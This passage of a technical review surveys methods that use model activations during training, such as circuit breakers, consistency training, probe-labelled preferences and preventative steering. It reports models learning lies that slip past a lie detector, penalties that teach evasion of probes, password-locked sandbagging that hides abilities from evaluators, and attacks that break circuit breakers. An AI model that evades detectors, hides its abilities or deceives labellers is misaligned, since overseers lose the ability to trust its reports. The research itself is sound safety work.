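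For a linear readout g(h) = q·h + c, the derivative is q everywhere and the response is the dot product q·v. Suppose the first entry of h is gender, with 1 for men and −1 for women, and the second is 1 for qualified applicants and −1 for unqualified ones. In the training data, every qualified applicant is a man and every unqualified one is a woman, so the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with correct scores of 1 and −1. Any weights with q₁ + q₂ = 1 fit these data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.5, 0.5), which gives a qualified woman, at (−1, 1), a score of 0. With v = (1, 0), the penalty is λq₁², and the only weights with zero total loss are (0, 1), which give her a score of 1. A probe can still read gender from the activation, whereas a penalty on a probe's score would have pushed the first entry towards zero.

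Fel and colleagues also measure the response in other ways.

| Measure | Response | Average square for a linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇g(h)·v | (q·v)² |
| Gradient × input | (∇g(h)·v)(h·v) | (q·v)² times the mean of (h·v)² |
| Shuffle | Change in g when h takes another example's value along v | (q·v)² times twice the variance of h·v |

With a linear readout and fixed activations, all three penalties are zero exactly when q·v = 0, so they favour the same solutions. They differ once the encoder can also change. The optimiser can then lower the gradient × input penalty by shrinking h·v instead of q·v. If it does, the model stops representing the concept, and the penalty acts as a penalty on expression.

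The choice of direction matters more than the choice of measure. In the first section's toy example, false claims lay at (2 + n, n) and true ones at (n, n), so the concept moved activations along (1, 0), while the best probe was (1, −1). The score of a readout with weights (1, 1) doesn't change along the probe's direction, yet it rises by 2 whenever a true claim becomes false. A penalty along the probe's direction would therefore completely miss the readout's reliance on the concept, which is why Fel and colleagues use the difference of means.

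### A test with birds

In the simplest demonstration, Fel and colleagues trained an image model, DINOv2, on photographs of 2,066 birds, with every land bird on a land background and every waterbird on a water background. The model could therefore fit the labels using either the bird or the background. The researchers estimated the background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and tested the model on all four combinations of bird and background.

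Accuracy on the worst combination was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with reliance penalties at the last layer. Because the encoder was also training, it moved the background to another direction when the penalised direction stayed fixed, so Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction every 100 steps. The background remained readable under the gradient penalty, but under gradient × input the activations for land and water backgrounds merged, as the formula allows.

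They also used the penalty on a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Such a classifier can learn to detect the chest drains used to treat them. A language model picked out suspicious features from a sparse autoencoder, without labels for drains. Penalising reliance on these features raised accuracy on the worst group from 33% to at least 56%, the accuracy achieved with balanced training data, though each test group had only 25 patients.

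### Sycophancy that no single example shows

In preference training, the unwanted concept can be much harder to find than a background. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training stages of OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training data. The paper's test, which Fel and colleagues adopted, measures how often the model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question after being told that the answer is wrong. This rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed at that level through the reinforcement learning that followed.

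The sycophancy came mainly from pairs in which a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a weak model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the full set. The strong model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the weak one, so training a student towards the strong model's answers and away from the weak model's may make it more sycophantic even when the answers have nothing to do with sycophancy. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the answers sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than chosen ones.

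Methods that look for the trait in individual examples therefore have little to detect. Fel and colleagues tried removing up to 30,000 pairs, penalising sycophantic answers, and inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to show the trait during training so that there is less pressure on it to learn the trait. Each method reduced sycophancy only by reducing how much the model learned from DPO, much as a lower learning rate would.

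For the reliance penalty, they used DPO's preference margin, the quantity inside the sigmoid in its loss, as the readout. Penalising how much the margin changes along the sycophancy direction discourages the model from widening the margin by becoming more sycophantic. They computed the direction before DPO, as the difference between mean activations for replies that gave in to a challenge and replies that held firm. Steering along it varied the rate of changed answers from 0% to 90%, which shows that the direction affects the behaviour.

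With the gradient × input penalty and the same preference data, the 7B model's sycophancy rate stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six general benchmarks. The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B with similar values of λ, though the 32B result is less certain because DPO had raised that model's sycophancy less. Preventative steering with the same direction had moderate success. The shuffle measure and a measure that adds random noise along the direction both failed.

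It is unclear whether the penalty reduced reliance in the intended sense. Fel and colleagues copied blocks of layers from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model to see which ones produced the improvement. Five consecutive layers around the penalised one recovered about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy. Single layers below the penalised one recovered up to 20%, while those above it recovered nothing. So the improvement came mostly from the encoder, not from a readout that had learned to ignore sycophancy. However, the original detector could still find sycophancy in the activations, with its AUC falling only from 0.98 to 0.93.

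The test also counts only changed answers, so a low rate does not show whether the model still accepts a correction when its answer is wrong.

### Circuit breakers

A reliance penalty constrains the model along one direction. Other losses set a target for the whole activation vector, so the developer needs only examples of texts whose activations should change, not a concept direction. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version called representation rerouting, now mostly of historical interest. It was designed to stop models from completing harmful answers even after an attack has got past their refusals.

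Let h₀ be the activation of a frozen copy of the starting model and h that of the model in training, both on the same text. The loss is

L = a · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful texts + b · ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary texts

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If a harmful text originally produced the activation (3, 4), the first term starts at 1 and reaches 0 if the activation moves to (4, −3). The maximum stops the optimiser from pushing beyond perpendicular. The second term keeps activations on ordinary texts where they were. Over training, the weight a falls by half while b rises from zero to match it.

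The loss specifies which activation the model should move away from, but not what it should write instead. Any vector perpendicular to that activation satisfies the loss, and the model's text often becomes incoherent once rerouting takes effect. This may be acceptable in a system meant to block dangerous content.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with direct harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none used in training. Average compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%, but Llama's refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Rerouting also cut compliance by more than 80% when the attack was a manipulated image and when a model with access to software tools received harmful instructions.

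A probe that left the model unchanged did nearly as well as rerouting. Zou and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect harmful activations and stop the answer, and set its threshold to give about the same rate of needless refusals as rerouting. Averaged over five of the test conditions, compliance on Mistral was 14.3% with the probe and 11.2% with rerouting, and on Llama it was 6.8% and 3.1%. The attackers did not know about the probe, which made its test easier.

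The strongest claims about robustness did not last long. One attack in the original tests, which optimises the vectors that represent the input tokens instead of searching for actual words, succeeded 9.6% of the time against the rerouted Llama. A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported 100% success with a few changes to the attack. Such attacks need access to the model's internals, and Schwinn cautions that the result may not carry over to attacks made of ordinary text.

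Rerouting has held up better against fixed interventions. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In an ordinary model of this kind, a fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability. After rerouting was applied to the activations that occur without the password, the same edit recovered none of it, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The model reroutes its activations on every pass, which undoes a fixed edit made earlier in the network. The result also shows that a method for blocking harmful answers can stop evaluators from finding out what a model can do.

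### Activation consistency training

Rerouting moves activations away from a bad state. Activation consistency training moves them towards a good one, using the model's own behaviour on a cleaner version of the prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from pairs of prompts. The clean prompt asks a question or makes a harmful request. The wrapped prompt adds something that should make no difference, such as the user's preferred wrong answer or a jailbreak, which is a text designed to get past a model's refusals. The loss is

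L = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. As before, h₀ comes from the frozen starting model, so only the wrapped prompt's activations move. If a shared token has activation (1, 2) in the clean prompt and (3, 1) in the wrapped one, its loss is 2² + 1² = 5. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching every token, but training became unstable. They also multiply the loss by 0.0001. Activations can reach magnitudes in the hundreds, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, so their squared differences are very large.

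Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting. Overwriting the activations at a single layer gave only 65%, which is why the loss covers every layer.

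Irpan and colleagues compared activation training with output-level consistency training, which teaches the model to answer the wrapped prompt with the text it wrote for the clean one. Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Output-level training was much better at stopping jailbreaks, which succeeded against Gemini 5.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% after activation training. But activation training left the model more helpful. It answered 88% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 76% after output-level training. Irpan and colleagues had expected activation training to either fail or do far better, and they write that this intuition was wrong.

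Later work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, is more favourable. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained five such models to resist jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text the model processes. They matched only about six tokens, where the model's turn begins. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model.

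On GPT-OSS-20B, output-level training defended better against fixed prompt injections from one benchmark, which succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 29.6% after activation training. When the attacker could adapt, activation training did better, with injections succeeding 37.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% after output-level training. Adaptive jailbreaks almost never succeeded against three of the five models after activation training, while output-level training was less reliable. However, Phi-4-reasoning resisted adaptive injections better after output-level training, but its ordinary accuracy fell, and neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B from them. Activation training also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by a few points.

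The difference may arise because output-level training has to teach the model to imitate hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens, while the activation loss acts before the reasoning starts. When Shah and colleagues replaced the activation-trained model's reasoning with a chain of thought that agreed to a harmful request, the model still refused.

The method works better on some kinds of failure than on others. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found it the strongest of four consistency methods on one sycophancy test. But when they trained on answers that an attacker had already begun, the activation loss became degenerate and contributed almost nothing, while output-level training completely removed the attack's effect. Activation training also made Gemma-3-27B express distress more often after repeated rejection, whereas output-level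 training nearly eliminated these expressions.

Both forms of consistency training depend on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. If it already gives a harmful answer there, training makes it give that answer more reliably. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak pairs in which the model had refused the clean request. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites Africa and Mani (2026) as showing that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment.

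## Using internal signals to label or select training data

Developers can also use probe scores before the optimiser runs, to label the better of two answers, filter training examples, or select rollouts for an update. The loss then contains no probe score, so no gradient can lower the score by changing the activations a text produces.

### From a probe score to a preference label

Suppose a model writes two replies to a rude comment, and a toxicity probe scores them 0.8 and 0.3. The developer labels the second reply as chosen (y⁺) and the first as rejected (y⁻), and trains on the pair with DPO. If m is the quantity inside the sigmoid in DPO's loss, the gradient is

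∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ]

At the start m = 0, so with β = 0.1 the factor in front of the bracket is −0.05. The update raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The formula doesn't include the scores 0.8 and 0.3, so scores of 0.51 and 0.49, which give the same label, would have produced the same update.

With DPO the texts are fixed in advance, so the policy can't search for ones that the probe scores wrongly, as it can with a detached reward. The probe's existing mistakes still harm training, though. If the probe gives low scores to politely worded abuse, training on its labels will make the model politely abusive.

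### Toxicity: labels against a loss penalty

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* tested both labels made by probes and a probe penalty in the loss. Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, and had it reply to toxic comments from online discussions. Each probe takes a reply's average activation at layer 20 as input. They trained it on 500 replies that an ordinary text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

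For the DPO version, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The reply with the lowest probe score was the chosen one, and the reply with the highest score was the rejected one. A second version used the average score of ten probes. The baseline used the text classifier to pick the pairs.

The supervised version trains the model to imitate 10,000 toxic comments, as a developer might do by training on unfiltered social media. Its loss is L_task + λ · s(h) with λ = 1, where h is the average activation over all tokens in a batch and s is a probe's score. The probe is frozen, but gradients flow through its score to the model. With ten probes, training uses one at a time in a fixed rotation.

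After training, Wehner and Fritz measured three kinds of probe: those used in training, held-out probes fitted to the original model but never used in training, and refitted probes.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs from text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
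| DPO, pairs from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The untrained model gave toxic replies 22–23% of the time. Probe-made labels therefore removed more than a third of the toxicity, slightly less than the classifier's labels did. The loss penalty barely slowed the rise in toxicity from imitating toxic comments, and strengthening it did not help much. In a separate comparison, the toxicity rate was 40% without a penalty and 34–39% at λ = 1,000, depending on how the ten probes were alternated. General language ability hardly changed in any version.

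Using ten probes did not reduce toxicity more than using one. It was associated with a higher AUC after DPO, but after supervised training a single refitted probe detected toxicity as well as before. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are mostly unnecessary if a developer can refit the probe.

Unexpectedly, probes worked better after training on probe-made labels than after training on the classifier's labels. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to keep the features the probe used to separate chosen replies from rejected ones, because the model has to make the same distinction, whereas a penalty in the loss gives it a direct way to evade the probe. The claim about the penalty follows from the gradient, but the claim about DPO is a guess, since neither DPO loss refers to the activations. Chance could also account for much of the gap. Each version had one training run,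 and toxicity was measured on 100 replies, of which only 11 to 15 were toxic after DPO. If the AUCs rest on similar numbers, a difference between 0.770 and 0.926 is within the range of noise.

The difference in toxicity between DPO and supervised training has a simpler cause. DPO compared better and worse replies that the model had written itself, while the supervised runs trained it to reproduce toxic text, with one averaged score per batch discouraging this. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of using a probe to label data instead of including it in the loss.

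### Lie detectors as labellers

Labels from a probe are more useful when human labellers can't see the problem, because a labeller who lacks the facts may well prefer a reassuring lie. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a scheme in which a detector flags possible lies for cheap labellers and sends the flagged answers to expensive labellers who can check them.

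DolusChat is a set of about 65,000 conversations. Each contains background facts, a question about them, a truthful answer, and an answer that the facts contradict. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the lie is that nothing has. The detector is a linear probe, trained on 5% of the data, on the last token at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

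Simulated labellers value a truthful answer at 1, a lie that the detector misses at 2 and a lie that it catches at −1. They prefer one answer to another with probability

P(a preferred to b) = exp(Rₐ) / (exp(Rₐ) + exp(R_b))

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth e² / (e² + e¹) = 73% of the time. The formula gives 12% for a detected lie, although Cundy and Gleave state about 5%.

They trained policies on these labels with DPO and with GRPO. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the labellers' preferences. The detector did not run during reinforcement learning, so the policy could exploit only what the reward model had learned about it.

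With GRPO, how often the policy lied depended strongly on the detector's true-positive rate, the share of lies it catches. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the policy's answers were lies. The policy lied in 93% of its answers in one run where the detector caught 57% of lies, and in 8% in another where it caught 95%. Policies trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates, and they lied gradually more often as the detector got worse. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, a DPO policy lied in 15% of its answers. Llama lied in 22% of its answers before any of this training.

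The GRPO policy must have found a kind of lie that the detector misses, because lying indiscriminately would have earned less than telling the truth. An undetected lie earns 2 points, a detected lie −1, and the truth 1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average, which is 0.29 at t = 0.57. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, by contrast, cheating increased the average reward even when the policy did not evade detection.

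This also explains why DPO policies lied less. GRPO compares eight of the policy's own answers to the same question, so the policy learns which wording the reward model scores higher. DPO trains on text the policy did not write (it is off-policy), and here it had only one pair per question. The policy could learn that labellers sometimes prefer lies, but it had little chance to learn which lies escape detection.

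The KL penalty strongly affected lying when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, GRPO policies trained with β below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time. Lying fell towards zero as β rose, because the penalty kept the policy close to a reference model that was mostly honest. At β = 0.001, nearly every answer followed one template, with a bracketed note about responding with caution followed by vague "initial reports". With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty made much less difference, and for DPO it made almost none.

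Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, but with a better reward model the detector would probably need to catch even more. High detection rates help partly because they leave the reward model too few examples of undetected lies to learn what those lies have in common. When the reward model was trained directly on the true reward values, which make the pattern easier to learn, policies became honest only once the detector caught more than roughly 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, but their lies are easier to detect. The detector's AUC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion.

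The expensive labellers also matter because they correct the detector's false alarms. In one variant, the detector's verdict was final, so truthful answers that it flagged also received −1. This would save about 48,600 expensive checks in a typical run. In preliminary results, policies were mostly honest when the detector caught 80–90% of lies, but lying increased again above 90%, where the detector also flags many truthful answers. Lying probably increased because the reward model learns from the false alarms what the detector responds to besides lying.

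### Dropping rollouts that pad their reasoning

A probe can also select rollouts during reinforcement learning. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used one to reduce "reasoning theater", in which a model keeps writing reasoning after it could already give the right answer. To find where this begins, they cut a chain of thought after each step and told the model to answer immediately. Once a cut yields the correct answer, all later steps count as theater. They trained the probe on these labels using a frozen copy of the starting model, and the same copy read the rollouts during reinforcement learning.

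If a rollout's average probe score reaches a threshold, the method sets that rollout's reward to zero before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, and then sets its advantage to zero. For example, if two of four rollouts are correct and the probe flags one correct and one wrong rollout, both flagged rollouts get zero reward and zero advantage.

| Rollout | Advantage in ordinary GRPO | Advantage with the filter |
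|---|---|---|
| Correct, stops at the answer | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Correct, flagged as theatre | +1.00 | 0 |
| Wrong, not flagged | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, flagged as theatre | −1.00 | 0 |

Training stops reinforcing theatre but does not directly discourage it. The last row shows a weakness, since a wrong answer that the probe flags receives no negative advantage.

Parekh and Goyal report reductions in theatre of 11–100% in four domains, but only the result on programming problems is convincing. The share of chains that the probe flagged there fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. The 100% reduction was on school mathematics, where flagged chains fell from three in 500 to none. On a general knowledge test they fell from eight in 500 to four, and the reduction for tool use is within the margin of error.

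Two checks that did not use the training probe support the programming result. GPT-4.1, which saw no probe scores, judged 73 of 100 filtered chains faithful, compared with 49 of 100 from ordinary GRPO. A new probe fitted to the trained policy found almost the same reduction as the original one. Shorter chains alone do not explain the result, because a length penalty shortened the chains more than the filter did but raised the flagged share to 37.4%. The method tests only whether a model stops once it can answer, so "faithful" does not mean that the written reasoning caused the answer.

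The effect on accuracy is less clear. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 77.8% to 83.0%. On programming, the filtered policy peaked higher during training (37% against 30%), but at the end it solved 18.3% of the test problems, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary policy. Each condition had one training run.

Dropping flagged rollouts worked less well against cheating in coding environments, where cheats that the probe missed kept becoming more common. Theatre is probably easier to remove because a correct answer gets the same reward with or without the padding, whereas a policy that stops cheating on a hard problem may get no reward at all.

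### Filtering the training set

The best-supported result on real training data comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B became more likely to comply with harmful requests, but only when the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri wanted to find the preference pairs that caused this change.

They took 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they ran both responses through the pre-DPO model and subtracted the refusal's average activation from the compliant response's. The mean of these differences is the behaviour vector. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activation from the chosen answer's, then ranked the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the behaviour vector. Swapping a pair's labels flips the sign of its cosine.

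In most of the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut harmful responses by 63%, without lowering scores for mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%, but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and excluding the four worst models cut harmful responses by 84%.

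When Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, the probe's ranking beat those of an LLM judge and a gradient-based method, but both did better than the probe when only a small number were removed. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. *Concept Influence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such a cheap ranking can work, showing that simple probe filters are first-order approximations of a fuller estimate of how each example affects a concept in the trained model. These filters remain competitive when the training data closely resemble the test cases.

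The same method failed on sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* applied it to the DPO data of OLMo 3 and removed as many as 60,000 pairs without reducing the behaviour. This can happen when many pairs each contribute a little to the trait. Suppose 100 pairs push the model towards a trait with a total strength of 50. Removing the top ten eliminates the push if those ten contribute 5 each, but leaves 90% of it if all 100 contribute 0.5 each.

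Sycophancy in OLMo 3 resembles the second case. Training on about 75,000 randomly selected pairs produced the full effect, so randomly discarding more than 70% of the data would not reduce it. The source of the answers mattered far more. Before DPO, the student gave in to users 12% of the time. This rose to 35% when the strong, sycophantic model's answers were the chosen ones, and fell to 0.6% when all the labels were reversed. The study's advice is to draw chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

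Filtering has even less effect in supervised fine-tuning. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and looked for the examples that caused seven behaviors, such as using bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with probes, an LLM judge, activation differences and gradients, then removed the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% did not make the phrase rarer. Deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

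Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly brings out an assistant character that the model had already acquired, along with all its habits. In support of this, many of the habits also appeared after training on coding problems alone. The one exception was refusing harmful requests, which did not appear after that training and which filtering did reduce. Goodfire's success was with the same kind of behaviour, so the evidence for filtering ordinary training data is narrower than the 63% figure suggests.

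Rosser and Lee's filters did work on a trait with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples with the highest probe scores reduced this to 2.7%. Filtering with the LLM judge reduced it to zero, so when the bad examples are obvious to a reader, the probe's main advantage is that it is cheaper to run.

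Internal features can also help a developer decide what to filter before training. Bhalla and colleagues compared sparse-autoencoder features in the chosen and rejected answers of OLMo 3's preference data, and used the differences to predict how DPO would change a Llama model's answers. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes across groups of features. The comparison also revealed pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and DPO did weaken the model's refusals. Chen and colleagues use steering vectors in a similar way to predict how training data will shift a model's traits.

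When Bhalla and colleagues used a linear probe for one kind of formatting to choose which tokens to drop from the loss, other kinds of formatting also became rarer. The probe may have detected formatted text in general. Filtering with individual sparse-autoencoder features was more selective but reduced the target formatting less.

In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, subtracting a concept score from DPO's implicit reward restored refusals better than filtering did. Filtering out a preference pair only removes that pair's effect on training, whereas a strong enough correction to the reward can train the model toward the opposite preference. Swapping the pair's labels can do the same, which may be why swapping worked better than removal in Goodfire's experiment.

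## Adding steering vectors during training

Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait's vector to the model only during training. The finished model usually shows less of the trait than it would have after training on the same data without the vector. This method keeps all the data. Filtering and relabelling work only if a developer can find the examples that teach the trait, and they lose whatever else those examples would have taught.

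### Why supplying a trait can keep a model from learning it

Let *a* be the part of an activation along the trait direction that the model's own weights produce, and let c be the amount the steering vector adds. Suppose *a* starts at 0 and the model predicts the training texts best when the total is 3. A simple loss with this property is

L = ½(a + c − 3)²

and its gradient with respect to *a* is a + c − 3. In ordinary fine-tuning c = 0, so the gradient starts at −3 and gradient descent raises *a* to 3. The model then has the trait wherever anyone uses it. If the vector supplies 3, the gradient is zero from the start. The weights have nothing to learn along this direction, and the trait disappears with the vector.

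| Amount the vector supplies | Loss at the start | Value of *a* after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 |
| 7 | 8 | −4 |

If the vector is too strong, the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with. In the last row, the vector makes the training texts harder to predict but still prevents the trait. By the same arithmetic, preventative steering should be able to remove a trait the model already has. If *a* starts at 3 and the vector adds 3, the total is 6, and training brings *a* down to 0.

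The argument assumes that adding the vector has the same effect on the model's predictions as learning the trait would. Suppose activations have one entry for the trait and a second for willingness to comply with harmful requests, and activations of (3, 0) fit the training data best. If the vector is (3, 1), the weights learn (0, −1) to compensate, and the model refuses more than before once the vector is removed. If the vector is (0, 3), the weights learn (3, −3), which is the whole trait plus a large side effect.

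The argument also assumes that every token needs the same shift. If half the tokens need a shift of 6 and the other half need none, adding a vector of 3 means the weights still have to learn a shift of +3 on the first half and −3 on the second.

Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, found evidence for the basic mechanism in a setting unrelated to unwanted traits. Their vector was the difference between a model's activations on reference answers to maths problems and on its own answers. They steered activations along this vector during fine-tuning but not at test time. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted activations along the vector, but fine-tuning with the vector present shifted them almost perpendicular to it (a cosine of about −0.05). The accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on school maths rose from 58.8% to 62.8%, averaged over three seeds. They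 suggest that the vector supplied the style of the reference answers, so the gradient updates could improve correctness instead.

### Persona vectors

Preventative steering comes from *Persona Vectors*, a July 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues. A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination. To extract one, a developer has the model answer questions that could bring out the trait, once under a system prompt that encourages it and once under one that discourages it. A second model discards answers that don't follow their prompt, and the developer takes the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers. *Inoculation Adapters* repeats this procedure, averaging the result over five pairs of prompts and using the layer where steering works best.

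Chen and colleagues reported that preventative steering suppressed the traits during training on data that would normally teach them, and largely preserved scores on the MMLU knowledge test.

In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025), two members of the team, compared preventative steering with subtracting the vector after training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. A new fact looks much like an invented one to the model, so this training can teach it to state things it does not know. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. Both methods could bring hallucination back to its original level. At the strength needed, subtracting the vector after training cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and lowered MMLU scores,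 while preventative steering kept accuracy at 79% and left MMLU scores intact.

This task suits the method because the model can learn the facts without becoming more willing to guess. Nanda considers this kind of acceptable alternative important.

Chen and Arditi also tried the method on correct medical answers, which teach none of the three traits. Evil stayed at zero, sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero, and MMLU hardly changed. A developer who is unsure whether a dataset is harmful therefore seems to lose little by steering, at least as measured by MMLU.

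### How well the simple argument holds up

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mainly with "evil" training data. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting and isolating that person. After ordinary fine-tuning on the most extreme data, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil on new questions, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. Adding twice the evil vector at one layer during training lowered the score to 33.3. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

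Several of Grant and colleagues' measurements fit the one-dimensional example. Without the vector, the gradient pushed activations towards evil, and with the vector it pushed them away. The method also removed an existing trait. When they took a model they had already made evil and trained it further on the same data, adding the vector left its evil score 61 points lower than training without it.

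The vector has to be much stronger than the example suggests. The loss on the training texts was lowest when the researchers added 0.75 times the vector, and the gradient along the trait direction changed sign near the same point. By the simple argument, the model should have learned almost none of the trait at that strength. But its trait score was still 63.3 at a strength of 1, and fell to 2.8 only at a strength of 9. Differences between tokens may be part of the reason, since the gradient can average zero while still pushing the model strongly towards the trait on the tokens that express it.

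A more direct test suggests that this is not the only reason. Grant and colleagues trained without a steering vector and deleted the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer and token. After one pass through the data, the model still scored 89.6 for evil, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training, so it evidently learned the trait through other directions. Reversing the component so that it always pushed away from evil lowered the score to 0.5, and forcing it towards evil on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7. Training for longer with forced gradients made the model's text incoherent, as did an oversized steering vector.

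Strong steering also blocks harmless learning. To measure this, the researchers rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, a habit the model should still learn if the method is selective. Without steering, 99.4% of the trained model's text was in capitals. At a steering strength of 2, this fell to 50.8%, and strengths of 3 or more blocked the habit along with most of the evil behavior.

A developer can check a vector before training by adding it to the model and measuring which way the gradient points. This check predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. At a strength of 5, the evil vector cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector left evil at 81.4. However, a reversed gradient does not guarantee strong protection. On the same model, the hallucination vector reversed the gradient but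 cut hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0.

### Side effects on refusal

A stable MMLU score is weak evidence of safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, with and without preventative steering, and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark. The table gives results at the highest steering strength they used, 3. Without steering, every fine-tuned model scored between 89% and 100% for the trait it had learned.

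| Trait | Model | Trait expression with steering | Compliance with harmful requests, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

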